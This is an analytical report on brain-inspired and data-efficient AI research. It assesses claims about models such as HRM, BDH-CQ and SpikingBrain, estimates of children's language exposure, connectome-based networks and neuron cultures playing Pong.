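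A small network can also do a great deal of work. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that reusing layers reduces the number of parameters much more than the amount of computation. TRM goes through 42 layers per pass, compared with HRM's 24, so it does about 1.75 times as much work with a quarter of the parameters. (This does not explain its better scores. On Sudoku, HRM with 48 layers per pass reached only 61.6%.)

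HRM's size is a poor guide to how much energy it would save, because it runs its network many times on each puzzle. For each ARC puzzle, it solves 1,000 altered versions and picks the two most common answers. Each version fills a grid of 900 cells and passes through 384 layers, 48 times the depth of the stored network. Multiplying 27 million parameters by 900 cells, 48 and 1,000 gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds. With the same arithmetic, an ordinary language model with 27 billion parameters could generate roughly 43,000 tokens, enough for a long chain of written reasoning. HRM would probably do nearly as well with fewer versions, since ARC Prize found that the final vote had limited impact.

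### From puzzles to language

Sapient's next model is a better test, because it handles ordinary text and its developers compared it with transformers trained with the same amount of computation. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scales the two-speed design up to 1 billion parameters. The fast module now runs three times before each run of the slow one. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100s and cost about $1,500. Sapient says the model competes with open models trained with 96 to 432 times as much computation.

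HRM-Text also differs from those models in how it learned. It trained only on questions or instructions paired with responses, and it predicted only the responses rather than every word of raw text. Its attention let each word of the question draw on later words as well as earlier ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues added these changes one at a time to HRM and to a transformer with 1 billion parameters. The table shows each version's average score over eight tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics.

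| Training method | Ordinary transformer | HRM |
|---|---|---|
| Predict all the text | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| Predict only the response | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Predict only the response, with two-way attention to the question | 65.3 | 73.4 |

The new training method raised the transformer's average by 23.4 points. Switching from the transformer to HRM then added 8.1 points. So about three-quarters of the total improvement came from the training method rather than the brain-inspired design.

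The headline 432-fold saving in computation depends even less on HRM-Text's brain-inspired design. The comparison is with Qwen3.5 2B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which averages 58.2 on the same eight tests. The ordinary transformer in the table averages 65.3 on about the same budget as HRM-Text, so its saving over Qwen is about as large. Qwen also had to learn many things that these tests do not measure. In *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), HRM-Text scored zero on a standard programming test, though it came close to Sapient's scores on most of the tests that both groups used.

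The remaining 8 points are still a substantial gain, and some of it seems to come from the two speeds. On DROP, a reading test, the transformer scored 75.3, a transformer that repeated the same layers scored 76.2, and HRM scored 82.2. The best ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, trained with about the same computation, scored 77.0. This is probably the best evidence that a brain-inspired arrangement can improve a language model. But it comes from the company selling the idea, and outsiders have checked HRM-Text's scores but not the comparison with transformers.

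An outside experiment in Han (2026), *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, points the same way. It trained language models of about 1.2 billion parameters that reuse their layers. A two-speed version reached a perplexity of about 65, while a version that repeated a single block stalled at about 2,000. A gap that large suggests the single-block version had hardly learned anything, and other researchers have trained repeating models successfully, so the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of using two speeds. An ordinary transformer with about twice as many weights still did slightly better than the two-speed model, and Han does not present the design as a practical replacement for ordinary transformers.

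Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, a Danish group, also used Sapient's design to train Mimir, a model with 1.78 billion parameters. Its latest version averaged 77.8 on seven English tests, just ahead of the 77.1 for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. This shows that people outside Sapient can train the design successfully. But the group did not train an ordinary transformer on the same data, and they suggest the data may explain part of the result.

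They also changed how often each module ran in the trained model. Running the fast module twice per cycle instead of three times cut its score on school mathematics problems from 87% to 81%. Running the slow module three times instead of twice cut it to less than 1%. The model had learned to work with exactly two slow steps, so this drop doesn't prove that the slow module is essential. An ordinary network might also fail if someone repeated a few of its layers without retraining it. To find out whether the two speeds are useful, researchers have to train a model without them, as ARC Prize did.

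Two-speed models save little computation when they answer. HRM-Text does about four times as much computation per token as a transformer of the same size that uses each layer once. Mimir runs about as fast as an ordinary model with the same number of layers, if each of Mimir's layers is counted every time it is used. The savings are in memory and training, so a company serving a billion users would not necessarily use less electricity.

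### Dragon Hatchling

The AI company Pathway takes different features from the brain. Its Dragon Hatchling design, which Kosowski and colleagues introduced in *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), uses many artificial neurons, few of which are active at once. It also has a memory of fixed size that changes as the model adds new information from the text it reads, a little as a synapse changes strength with use. In an ordinary transformer, by contrast, the record of earlier text grows with every token.

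Pathway's successor model, BDH-CQ, applies the design to ARC puzzles. It reads a puzzle's examples into this memory, then revises an internal draft several times before producing a grid. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 150-million-parameter version solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for $0.0007 each. Unlike HRM, it did not train on examples from the test puzzles, so its task was harder and closer to what a language model has to do.

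BDH-CQ's price is impressive, but it is only loosely comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, solved 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle. After OpenAI cut its prices, BDH-CQ was about 11 times cheaper. Pathway's figure is the cost of renting a GPU for 0.85 seconds, while OpenAI's is what a customer pays, which presumably includes a margin. BDH-CQ was also trained specifically on puzzles of this kind, whereas Luna is a general-purpose model.

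Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, credits the design. "The bottleneck was never intelligence. It was design," she says in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Pathway's brain-inspired architecture development on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*. To show that the design is responsible, Pathway would need to train an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same puzzles, with the same number of revisions, because HRM's history suggests that the revisions alone could account for much of the score. Outsiders cannot easily run this comparison because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret.

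Prominent researchers reproduced the 29.5% score without access to the model's weights. Live Science reported this as independent verification, but the researchers also co-wrote the paper. Checking the score also cannot show what produced it.

### AXIOM, SpikingBrain and MythWorx

AXIOM, from the company VERSES, differs most from conventional AI because it uses no neural network or gradient descent. It learns simple video games by describing the screen as a collection of objects and keeping probabilities for what kinds of object there are and how they move and interact. When something happens that fits none of its categories, it can add a new one. Like Stanhope AI's software, it draws on Friston's theory of the brain.

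*AXIOM* (2025) reports that VERSES's system learned better than conventional game-playing networks when each had only 10,000 steps of play, and that it had about a tenth as many parameters. Giving every system the same amount of play makes this a fairly good comparison. But VERSES built in the assumption that the world consists of objects, which helps a lot in games where coloured shapes bounce off one another. The other networks had to discover objects for themselves, so the result does not show whether the advantage came from the brain theory or from that assumption. Such games are also very different from the tasks that most AI customers pay for.

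The SpikingBrain models come from Chinese researchers, not a startup, and are by far the largest brain-inspired models here, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues report in *SpikingBrain* (2025) that the models match many open transformers with less than 2% of the usual training data. The researchers built them by converting existing language models and training them further. The 2% doesn't include what the original models had already learned, so it isn't evidence that spiking networks need less data.

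*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which describes the next version, reports that the smaller SpikingBrain model began responding to a text of 4 million tokens over 100 times as fast as a conventional model. The speedup probably comes from linear attention and has little to do with spikes. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the text only doubles the work. In an ordinary transformer, doubling the text roughly quadruples the work of relating tokens to one another. Models with no link to the brain also use linear attention.

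Another claim is that the spikes reduce energy use more than 40-fold. The researchers call this figure theoretical, and it covers only arithmetic. It leaves out the energy used to move data, which often reversed such savings in Yan and colleagues' calculations.

MythWorx, an American startup, has published the least evidence. It says its Echo Ego v2 model uses a tenth of the power of a typical language model and scored 71.24% on MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 exam-style questions (The Next Platform, *MythWorx Mashes Up Neuromorphic And GenAI To Take On Model Giants*, 2025). It also says the model answers up to eight times faster and needs no pretraining to do well.

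MythWorx does not say which model it considers typical, and that choice could decide the result. Echo Ego v2 has 14 billion parameters, according to TechIntelPro. Any ordinary model of that size does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as one with 140 billion parameters, so a tenfold saving could come from size alone. The claim about pretraining is harder to believe, because a network that starts with random weights contains no information about history or chemistry and must learn it somewhere before it can pass an exam. The company presumably means something narrower than it sounds. It has since announced a product that supposedly needs only 2% of the power of most language models, in *New AI solution drives high confidence output at 2% of power required*.

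### How do the sizes compare?

All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones. According to Linford (2026), in *Xiaomi opens the frontier as transparency becomes the floor*, Xiaomi released an open model with a trillion parameters in September 2026. That is about 1,000 times the size of HRM-Text. A design that helps a small network may help a large one less, because the large one already has many layers to work through a problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested HRM-Text at only two sizes, 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, and left larger models to future work.

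In the table, sizes leave out puzzle identifiers, and the third column gives how many times larger a trillion-parameter model is.

| Model | Largest size | Trillion-parameter model is larger by | Matched baseline? | Who ran the test? | Did a brain-inspired part cause the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 37,000 times | Same parameters, but not the same computation | Sapient, then ARC Prize | The two speeds added about 5 points at most |
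| TRM | 7 million | 140,000 times | Yes, against HRM on Sudoku | Samsung | It did better without separate modules |
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 1,000 times | Yes, for training computation | Sapient; a Danish group rechecked the scores | Partly, in Sapient's own tests |
| Mimir | 1.78 billion | 560 times | No | Its developers | Not shown |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 6,700 times | No | Pathway and outside co-authors | Not shown |
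| AXIOM | About a tenth of its baselines | Not comparable | Same amount of play | VERSES | Not separated from built-in assumptions about objects |
| SpikingBrain | 76 billion | 13 times | No | Its developers | Not shown; the energy saving is theoretical |
| Echo Ego v2 | 14 billion | 71 times | No | MythWorx | Not shown |

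## Can AI learn from as little data as a child?

No AI system is known to have learned to talk and reason as well as a child from as few words as a child hears. Leading models train on roughly 100,000 times as much language as a person takes in while growing up, though the figure depends heavily on what one counts. Flapping Airplanes has raised over $1 billion to close this gap, but it doesn't appear to have published any evidence that it can.

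### The case for a better method

The company argues that people learn from far less data than AI does, so a better method than today's must exist. Aidan Smith, a co-founder who used to work at the brain-implant company Neuralink, called the brain an "existence proof" in a February 2026 interview. He doesn't want to copy the brain, because neurons are much slower than computer circuits and he therefore expects the best method for a computer to differ from both the brain's and the transformer's. Index Ventures similarly thinks human learning suggests there are "new learning paradigms" that nobody has found yet.

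Asher Spector said in the same interview that the company was looking for thousandfold gains in data efficiency. If people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models, as the company estimates, a thousandfold gain would still leave AI 100 to 1,000 times less data-efficient than people.

### Counting the words

An essay called *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that is 11.7 million words a year, or about 210 million by age 18. The essay rounds this to 200 million tokens and compares it with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model. At 20 trillion tokens, a model has read 100,000 times as much as the person, and at 200 trillion, a million times as much, which matches the company's range. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the largest models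 at tens of trillions, which supports the lower end of that range.

The ratio is even larger for a young child. At this rate, a four-year-old who speaks fluently has heard at most about 47 million words, so 20 trillion tokens would be more than 400,000 times as much.

But the company description on startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes* page says people encounter "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood", over ten times the essay's figure. The table shows how much this difference matters. Its last row uses 50 billion tokens as an example because the essay puts a person's total at tens to hundreds of billions, including what they see, hear and touch.

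| What counts as the person's data | Amount by adulthood | Ratio for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens | Ratio for 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | 200 million | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| "A few billion" tokens, taken as 3 billion | 3 billion | 6,700 | 67,000 |
| Words and other sensory data | 50 billion | 400 | 4,000 |

None of these ratios strictly measures data efficiency, which is how little data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The person and the model reach different levels. A leading model can answer questions about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, and much of its training data supplied knowledge that no single person has.

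Older models allow a slightly fairer comparison. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,500 childhoods' worth of words, and wrote fluent English, though it often reasoned badly. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, trained on roughly a billion words of books, about five childhoods' worth, and could not hold a conversation. So for fluent language alone, the gap may be closer to a thousandfold than a millionfold. This estimate is rough, because the 2018 model was tiny by current standards and a better one might have learned more from the same books.

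### What else does a child have?

The genome can hold learning rules but not a trained brain, as the section on energy explained, which counts against the common objection that evolution has already done most of a child's training. *The data black hole* suggests that evolution found the right settings and loss functions, and credits the researcher Adam Marblestone with the view that the loss functions mattered more. A loss function is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Language models mostly have one, based on predicting the next token, whereas a brain might have many, such as one that makes a baby attend to faces and another that makes it practise sounds.

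This objection partly supports Flapping Airplanes' case. If people learn efficiently because of inherited loss functions, engineers might be able to write similar ones. The Decoder lists new loss functions among the changes the company's plan would require.

The essay also argues that evolution cannot explain why models need so much data for each new skill after their initial training. AI developers pay specialists to produce examples of specific tasks, such as turning old documents into polished Word files, and a single skill can take hundreds of specialists. Models then practise by reinforcement learning, in which the training program generates attempts at a task and makes the successful ones more likely. It may generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem a student would try once or twice.

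That is a good argument about training, but trained models can learn some tasks from very few examples. The best language models solve most ARC puzzles from the few examples in the prompt. Their weights don't change, so they need the examples again next time, whereas a child who learns a game can still play it the next day. The missing ability may therefore be retaining what they learn from a few examples, which is a narrower problem than learning everything from a few.

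Children also get data from their senses. The essay argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else with much less sensory data, and that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is fairly strong evidence that children don't need a huge volume of sights and sounds, but it doesn't show that they could learn from text alone. A blind child can still hold a cup while someone says "cup", and a deaf child can still point at things and get an answer. Children also choose what to look into next and have other people to correct them, while a model in its initial training just gets the next batch of text.

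Driving is a useful case because experience of the world clearly matters to it. According to the essay, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of watching how objects move, the essay estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. But a company that puts thousands of cars on the road needs them to drive much better than a new teenage driver, so this is again a comparison between different levels of skill.

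### Would a bigger model need less data?

By the essay's rough estimate, leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, or one for every 20 synapses in the brain. Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that making them 20 times larger would close the gap in data efficiency.

The best-known formula for this comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. It predicts a language model's loss, or average error at predicting the next token, from its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

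loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and *A* and *B* are constants. The middle term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the last term is the error added by having too little data. A larger model reduces only the middle term.

Suppose developers split their computing budget between parameters (*N*) and data (*D*) in the best possible way. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so at the best split, raising either one by 1% must lower the loss by the same amount. This means 0.34 times the parameter penalty equals 0.28 times the data penalty. If we set the data penalty to 1, the parameter penalty is 0.82 and the total is 1.82.

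With infinitely many parameters, the parameter penalty would vanish, so the data penalty could rise to 1.82 times its original value without making the model worse. The model would then need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data, which the essay rounds to 10. By the same calculation, a model 20 times larger would need about 4.5 times less data.

Making models larger therefore falls far short of even a thousandfold saving in data, and the essay concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation has two limitations. First, developers often train smaller models on more text than the best split would suggest, because small models are cheaper to run, and enlarging those models would save more data. Second, the formula describes models that read each piece of text about once, with ordinary training methods, so it is a poor guide to what a model could learn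 by studying the same text repeatedly. Still, the calculation supports the company's view that something other than size has to change, though that change need not come from biology.

### Saving data can use more energy

The 20-fold larger model trains on 4.5 times less data, but each token takes 20 times as much computation, so training takes about 4.4 times as much computation in total. Every answer also takes about 20 times as much computation.

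Rereading has a similar effect. A model that goes through the same text ten times uses no extra data but about ten times as much computation. Eventually it overfits: it memorises accidental details of the text and gets worse at predicting new text.

Regularisation, one of several conventional ways to limit overfitting, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. In the one-weight network from the first section, where *x* is 2 and the right answer is 3, the weight settled at 1.5. If we add *w*² to the squared error, it settles at 1.2. With a single perfect example, this only makes the answer worse. With noisy data and billions of weights, it discourages the extreme values that a network needs to memorise chance patterns.

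An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained models. If the right answer is 3 and two models predict 3.4 and 2.8, their average is 3.1, which is closer than either. Averaging helps only if the models make different mistakes, and a ten-model ensemble takes ten times as much computation to train and run as one of its members. Developers can reduce the computation needed to run it through distillation, which means training one smaller model to imitate the ensemble's predictions, but this extra step adds to the computation used in training.

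These methods come from statistics and machine learning rather than neuroscience. Experience replay, which lets a game-playing system learn repeatedly from stored moments of play, has a better claim to a biological origin. In 2015, DeepMind described it as biologically inspired, because brains also seem to replay memories. Replay reduces the data a system needs by using more computation.

It is not obvious whether replay and imagined practice should count as data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned from about 40 million games against itself and no human games. A reply to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* imagines that it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had played the rest "in its head", and argues that the 40 million would still matter. It also points out that a person replaying a memory is mostly not paying attention to anything new, so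 replay takes the place of fresh experience. (Sleep is an exception, since the brain can replay memories then without missing much.)

Both counts are useful. A robot maker might care only about the 100 real games, because real practice is slow and can break the robot, while a simulated attempt costs very little. But anyone paying for the electricity has to count all 40 million.

Ben Spector, another founder of Flapping Airplanes, also expects trade-offs. He said in the February interview that a different kind of system would be better in one area and worse in another. He didn't say what would be worse, but an obvious possibility is that it would need more computation. An investor hoping that the company will reduce AI's electricity use would therefore need evidence that its systems use less energy as well as less data.

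### What the companies have shown

Flapping Airplanes had apparently published no measurement of data efficiency by early December 2026. It has promised "weird, new ideas", according to The Decoder, but it hasn't said what they are. Asher Spector declined to give a timeline for solving the research problem or for selling anything.

Ben Spector argues that radical research can be cheaper than gradual improvement. A small improvement may disappear in a larger model, so testing it is expensive, whereas a radical idea usually fails in its first small test. Small tests are a sensible way to reject bad ideas quickly, but a radical idea that works in a small model might also fail in a large one, so confirming a good idea can still be expensive.

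The company could provide useful evidence without revealing its method. For example, it could train a model on 100 million words and report how many words a well-tuned transformer needed to match it on the same tests, along with the computation each used. If the transformer needed 100 billion words, that would demonstrate the thousandfold gain at that scale. Repeating the test with a model trained on a billion words would show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with more data.

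Core Automation, a rival, aims to use 100 times less data. Jerry Tworek founded it in 2026 after seven years at OpenAI, where he thought this kind of fundamental research was no longer possible, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company wants to build models that learn continuously from experience, using new learning algorithms and designs that improve with size faster than transformers do. Its long-term plans include building self-replicating factories and making other planets habitable.

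The company raised its first $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*. In August it was seeking up to $500 million more, Axios (2026) reported, citing a securities filing. It had no commercial product as of May, and it doesn't appear to have published results on data efficiency.

Core Automation doesn't base its plans on the brain, so it isn't really a brain-inspired company. It intends to start by automating its own research with AI agents. *The data black hole* describes a similar plan at the large laboratories, which hope to automate AI research first and then use the automated researchers to solve the data problem. If that works, models trained on trillions of tokens might discover how to learn from millions, and Flapping Airplanes would have to find a method before they do.

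### Who needs to learn from less data?

For common office work, data efficiency may not matter much. It would be impractical for a person to read every public program on GitHub before writing one, but an AI company can afford to train a model that way, the essay argues, because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions. The commercial case for data-efficient AI is stronger where data is scarce or where every customer needs something different.

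Robotics is probably the best example. Text was already on the internet, but nobody had recorded most of the movements a robot needs to learn. The robotics startup microagi pays 20,000 people in 15 countries to film themselves working (Stanciuc, 2026, *An F1 aerodynamicist just raised $55m to teach factory robots*). Asher Spector notes that people can already operate robots remotely to do useful jobs, which suggests that the machines are good enough but the data is missing. The essay adds that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI complex, open-ended tasks.

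Others are working on the same problem without a general theory of learning. Machenta raised $40 million in October 2026 to teach robots a task from a single demonstration (Dina, 2026, *Machenta's $40M seed bets robots can learn without real-world data*). A customer could test this in an afternoon by showing the robot a new task once. If Machenta's approach works, robot makers may not need to wait for a new kind of AI.

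In science, new data can be expensive to produce, whatever the price per token. A laboratory that runs ten experiments a week produces 520 results a year. If models became a thousand times more data-efficient, those results would be as useful to a model as 520,000 are now. This assumes that the gain would carry over from language to experiments, which nobody has shown.

Ordinary companies also have small collections of their own data, such as records of how their staff handle unusual orders. Spector suggested that a model a million times more data-efficient would probably be a million times easier to deploy across the economy. That is surely too optimistic, because companies still have to connect the model to their systems, secure it and check its work. Many companies can already put the relevant documents in the prompt without training anything. A data-efficient model would have to improve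 on that, perhaps by remembering what it learned from one order when it handled the next.

AI developers might be the first large customers. According to the essay, suppliers of expert examples and practice tasks already earn billions of dollars a year, and a method that needed only a few examples per skill could save developers much of that money. One supplier it names is Mercor, which Ben Spector helped shape through his incubator, according to Index Ventures. If Flapping Airplanes succeeds, Mercor could lose a good part of its business.

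## Can real neurons be studied or used to build better AI?

Real neurons might help build better AI, but no company has shown this yet. Networks built from the wiring of a fruit fly's brain have beaten comparable networks at a few small tasks, and neurons in a dish seem to improve at the video game Pong within minutes. Neither kind of experiment has shown an energy saving. Flourish hopes to find the brain's methods by studying neurons, while The Biological Computing Co. (TBC) and the Australian company Cortical Labs want to compute with living ones.

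### How do researchers map a brain?

Connectomics is the mapping of connections between neurons. Researchers cut preserved brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph each one with an electron microscope, at a resolution of about 10 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome, of which neurons connect and how many synapses join each pair.

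The software sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one, so people have to check its work. Schons writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has far more branches. A mouse has about 70 million neurons. At 40 hours each, checking them all would take 1.4 million people a year.

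In 2023, the Wellcome Trust put the cost of mapping a mouse brain at $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for checking. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that cuts the human work about 80-fold. If the cost of checking fell by the same factor, the total would be roughly $290 million to $560 million. Schons gives one estimate of $100 million over five years and another in the "low hundreds of millions". The higher estimate is easier to believe, since the lower one also depends on new imaging methods working at full scale. One such method swells the tissue to 20 times its normal size so researchers can use cheaper light microscopes.

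Complete brain maps so far cover only very small animals, such as worms and fruit flies. The MICrONS consortium reconstructed more than half a billion synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and also recorded neurons firing in the same animal, according to the McGovern Institute's *all the connections* (2025). The human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, and Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion.

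### What does a wiring diagram leave out?

A connectome gives the number of synapses but not their strength. Suppose neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B has five. A looks more important, but if each of B's synapses is three times as strong as each of A's, B has 1.5 times as much influence. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) points out that a connectome also doesn't show how easily a neuron fires, how fast it responds or how quickly its synapses change with experience. Hormones and other chemicals change how a circuit behaves, but ordinary electron microscope images show little of this. The tissue is dead, so the connectome captures a single moment and doesn't show learning.

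Recording living neurons could supply some of the missing values, but this is harder than mapping them. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would produce 700 times as much data.

Critics of brain simulation often mention the worm *C. elegans*. It has only about 300 neurons and researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has a working simulation of it. Schons replies that the worm is an awkward case because it wriggles too much for anyone to record more than about half its neurons at once. That is a fair defence of simulation, but it also means that a complete wiring diagram has not been enough to simulate the worm, even after 40 years.

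An AI company doesn't need to simulate a whole brain, and doing so wouldn't save energy. Schons estimates that even a very simple simulation of every human neuron would need 20,000 GPUs. At 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains. To save energy, a company has to work out which features of the brain matter and leave out the rest.

### Flourish's plan

Flourish intends to turn what it learns from connectomes into new algorithms and model designs that could run on existing chips, according to The Next Web. Everything in its plan is still a goal. By the company's figures, its target would cut a GPU's power draw from about 600 watts to below 60, which is still about three times what a human brain uses.

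The planned laboratory will study cortical columns, among other things. A column is a narrow cylinder of neurons that runs through the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Similar columns seem to repeat across the cortex, though neuroscientists disagree about how alike they are and whether each works as a unit. If the cortex reuses one basic circuit, Flourish could learn a lot from a very small piece of brain.

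Mapping a column should also be affordable. One model of a column in the mouse visual cortex has 50,000 neurons. Schons estimates that checking a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, so checking the whole column would cost $50 million, or roughly $600,000 if software cut the work 80-fold. A company with $500 million could map several columns and compare them. It would then have to work out what the circuit computes, which a microscope can't show, so the hoped-for breakthrough within five years is very hard to forecast.

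Flourish's nearer-term goals depend less on new neuroscience. Besides the continuously learning model for consumer devices, it is developing a memory management system meant to reduce the data needed for training, according to SiliconANGLE. The company doesn't appear to have published benchmark results for either.

### Do networks with real wiring work better?

The closest thing to a published result from Flourish is an academic paper, *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). One co-author is Joshua Vogelstein, whom Catalio Capital, a Flourish investor, lists as a co-founder of Flourish. Another co-author works at Catalio.

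Yu and colleagues built a network from the complete connectome of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They fixed the connection strengths using the synapse counts and trained only the weights into and out of the network. It classified 58% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 52% for a network with the same number of trained weights and a fixed random layer in the middle. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the scores were 98% and 97%.

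The fly network passed signals through its fixed connections several times, whereas the other network used its random layer only once. Repetition alone might explain the gap, as it explained most of HRM's gain on puzzles. Testing this would have required shuffling the fly's connections and running the test again, which Yu and colleagues did not do. The 58% score is also low compared with the roughly 94% from the conventional network that Chen trained with backpropagation.

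Their chess results have a similar problem. After training on 10,000 games, a model containing the fly network solved 59% of chess puzzles, far more than transformers trained on as few games. But another program had turned each position into a diagram of possible moves, with captures and defences marked, before it reached the fly network. The best score, 91.7%, came from a different version that also searched six moves deep, while the transformer it beat did not search.

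A stricter test compares the real wiring with rewired copies. To make a copy, a program picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C connects to B. After many swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before, but its partners are largely random.

*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) made this comparison using the entire nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections. Training could change the strength of each connection but not add new ones. The network with the real wiring got 92.8% of unfamiliar sums with totals up to 100 right, while the rewired networks averaged 67.9%. A second task was to match descriptions in simple English to sequences of simulated sensations on the fly's legs. The real wiring scored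 61.6% and the rewired networks 44.2%, while guessing would give about 17%. In a larger comparison, none of 20 rewired networks did as well as the real one.

This is probably the best evidence that real wiring can help a network learn something the animal never evolved to do. But adding small numbers is a very easy task for a network with 25.6 million weights. Cho and colleagues also tested a conventional network with about as many weights, but it scored only 8.7% on the language task, which is worse than guessing. The test is therefore weak evidence of how the fly's wiring compares with a well-designed conventional network.

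The useful feature may also be simple. In the real wiring, about 30% of connections are matched by one running the other way, compared with 0.5% in the rewired networks. If these two-way links are the useful feature, engineers could add them to any network without mapping a brain. Cho and colleagues suggest testing this with rewired networks that keep the two-way links.

In another study, the advantage of real wiring depended on the networks' starting weights. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of motion. After five training steps, its error was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with random wiring, but both networks had started from weights already trained for the real wiring. When they started from the same random weights, the gap vanished. Dhiman trained for at most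 ten steps, so the experiment shows only that the real wiring gave no advantage early in training.

The values missing from a connectome can reverse a result. Liu modelled the part of the fly's brain that learns to associate smells with rewards and punishments. When each network used its own best settings, the real wiring remembered 9 percentage points more than a shuffled version. When Liu allowed only settings that fit measurements from real flies, the real wiring did 9 points worse. At the most realistic setting, it failed to learn at all, which suggests that the model is missing something, since real flies learn well. Some findings held in every test, including that separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improved learning.

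None of this establishes that real wiring saves energy, and one result gives reason for doubt. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes image-recognition models based on the fly's visual system. The models used their parameters efficiently but needed more arithmetic than ResNet18, a standard image network. Flourish is promising lower power use, so a design that needs more arithmetic would not help it much.

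### How does a dish of neurons play Pong?

Living-neuron computing doesn't require researchers to understand the neural circuit. They grow neurons on a chip covered with a grid of tiny electrodes. When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes briefly, and a nearby electrode detects the change. The same kind of electrode can also deliver a small pulse that makes nearby neurons fire. A computer can therefore send information to the neurons as a pattern of pulses and read their response as a pattern of firing.

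*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cortical Labs used this method in DishBrain. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The electrode used indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, indicated its distance. The computer moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two sets of regions was more active.

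When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same brief, regular burst. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of random pulses. The idea came from Karl Friston, a co-author, whose theory predicts that neurons will change their activity to avoid unpredictable input.

In 20-minute sessions, cultures of mouse neurons and cultures of human neurons both had longer rallies after the first five minutes than during them. Chips without cells did not improve, and neither did a paddle driven by random noise or cultures that received no information about the ball. In a second experiment, cultures that got both the regular and the random pulses improved, while those that received the ball's position but no feedback did not.

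### Did the cultures learn?

These controls are good evidence that feedback changed the neurons' behaviour. If learning means improving at a task in response to feedback, the cultures probably learned. Kagan and colleagues also call the cultures sentient, meaning only that they respond and adapt to sensory input.

A sceptic could argue for a simpler explanation, in which random pulses might disrupt the pattern of activity that came before a miss, while a hit leaves the pattern mostly alone. Patterns that happen to hit the ball would then last longer, even if the culture stored nothing about the game. This fits the lack of significant improvement over three days of testing. The human neurons also began worse than the controls, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. The main experiment's 239 sessions with mouse and human neurons came from only 20 cultures, so the evidence is weaker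 than the number of sessions suggests.

The cultures were not good at Pong, either. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they averaged about 69 rallies in 20 minutes. That is a miss roughly every 17 seconds, including the pause after each one. The paper also compared DishBrain with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each given 70 rallies to match one session, and found that the cultures generally did better.

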